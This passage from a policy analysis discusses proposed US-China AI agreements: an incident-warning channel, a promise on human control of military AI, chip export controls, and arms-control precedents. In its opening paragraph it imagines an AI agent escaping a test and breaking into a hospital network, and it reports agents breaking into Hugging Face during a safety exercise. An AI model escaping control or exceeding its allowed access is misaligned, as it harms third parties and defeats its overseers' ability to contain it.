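The incident channel is probably the most useful of these. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. VOA recounts a similar case, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If Chinese investigators traced the hospital break-in to the United States before anyone in Washington called, they might take it for a deliberate attack. A warning would make both countries safer, so each has some reason to give one even without a penalty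 for silence.

But by sending a warning, the United States would also reveal to a rival that an American company had lost control of a system, and roughly what that system could do. American labs are ahead, so they will probably have more of the early incidents to report, and the United States would give China more information than it received. A government could also launch a deliberate attack and call it an accident.

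The governments have not said which incidents they would report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. The main U.S. rules of this kind are state laws with deadlines that generally run from 72 hours to 15 days, so the attack on the hospital could be over before the company had to report it.

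A government can refuse to answer even when a communication channel works. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The promise about military AI would be the hardest to check. If drones sank an American ship, investigators might recover parts of them from the sea, but they could not tell from the wreckage whether an officer had approved the target. The accused government would hold the records that could show this, and it could alter them. It could also use a software update to change how autonomously the drones operated.

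For now the promise requires little of the United States, because a Pentagon directive from 2012 already required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The promise could constrain the country more as armed forces rely more on fast, autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Such a command could still comply with the loosest of Bessent's versions of the promise, as long as an officer gave the order to begin.

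### The race alongside the talks

Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American development. Two days before he received Xi in Washington, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", as The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports. After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He also said "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he will find it hard to accept any limit that might put the American lead at risk.

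The United States also tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new rule took effect on the day the leaders met. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, also helped restrict China's access to chips. The rule broke none of the year's promises on AI, since none of them covers chips. But it gave Chinese officials a good reason to doubt that the United States wanted to share the burden of restraint.

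China presents itself as the more willing side. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The foreign ministry also wants the UN to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. At the Washington summit, Xi asked the two countries to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

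This position suits a country that is behind. Global rules would probably restrict the leader most, and a less wary United States would sell China more chips. China does not offer to limit its own training runs in any of these statements, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a deep agreement if the United States proposed one.

### First steps or small concessions

Arms control has often started with small steps like these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement on AI could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Officials who had handled a few incidents together might also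 find it easier to negotiate inspections.

But by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and the hotline might have led to no further agreements if the United States had kept its earlier lead. The recent record with China is also discouraging. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office.

Bessent has linked the talks to the American lead in AI. In May he said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that they would be talking if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world". Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing quoted in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive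 momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

So far the record fits this less hopeful reading better, because no item affects the American lead. The promises fall short of even the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which the two leaders would renounce the first use of AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, according to VOA. He still sees some value in the talks, which could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence.

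Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably made talks on AI safety less likely, because Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and do not know whom to deal with. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects more retaliation on both sides once the new Congress meets in January. A realistic next step would be for the two governments to agree on a list of reportable incidents and name an office in each capital to receive the warnings. This would make the channel usable without requiring the United States to slow its AI development.
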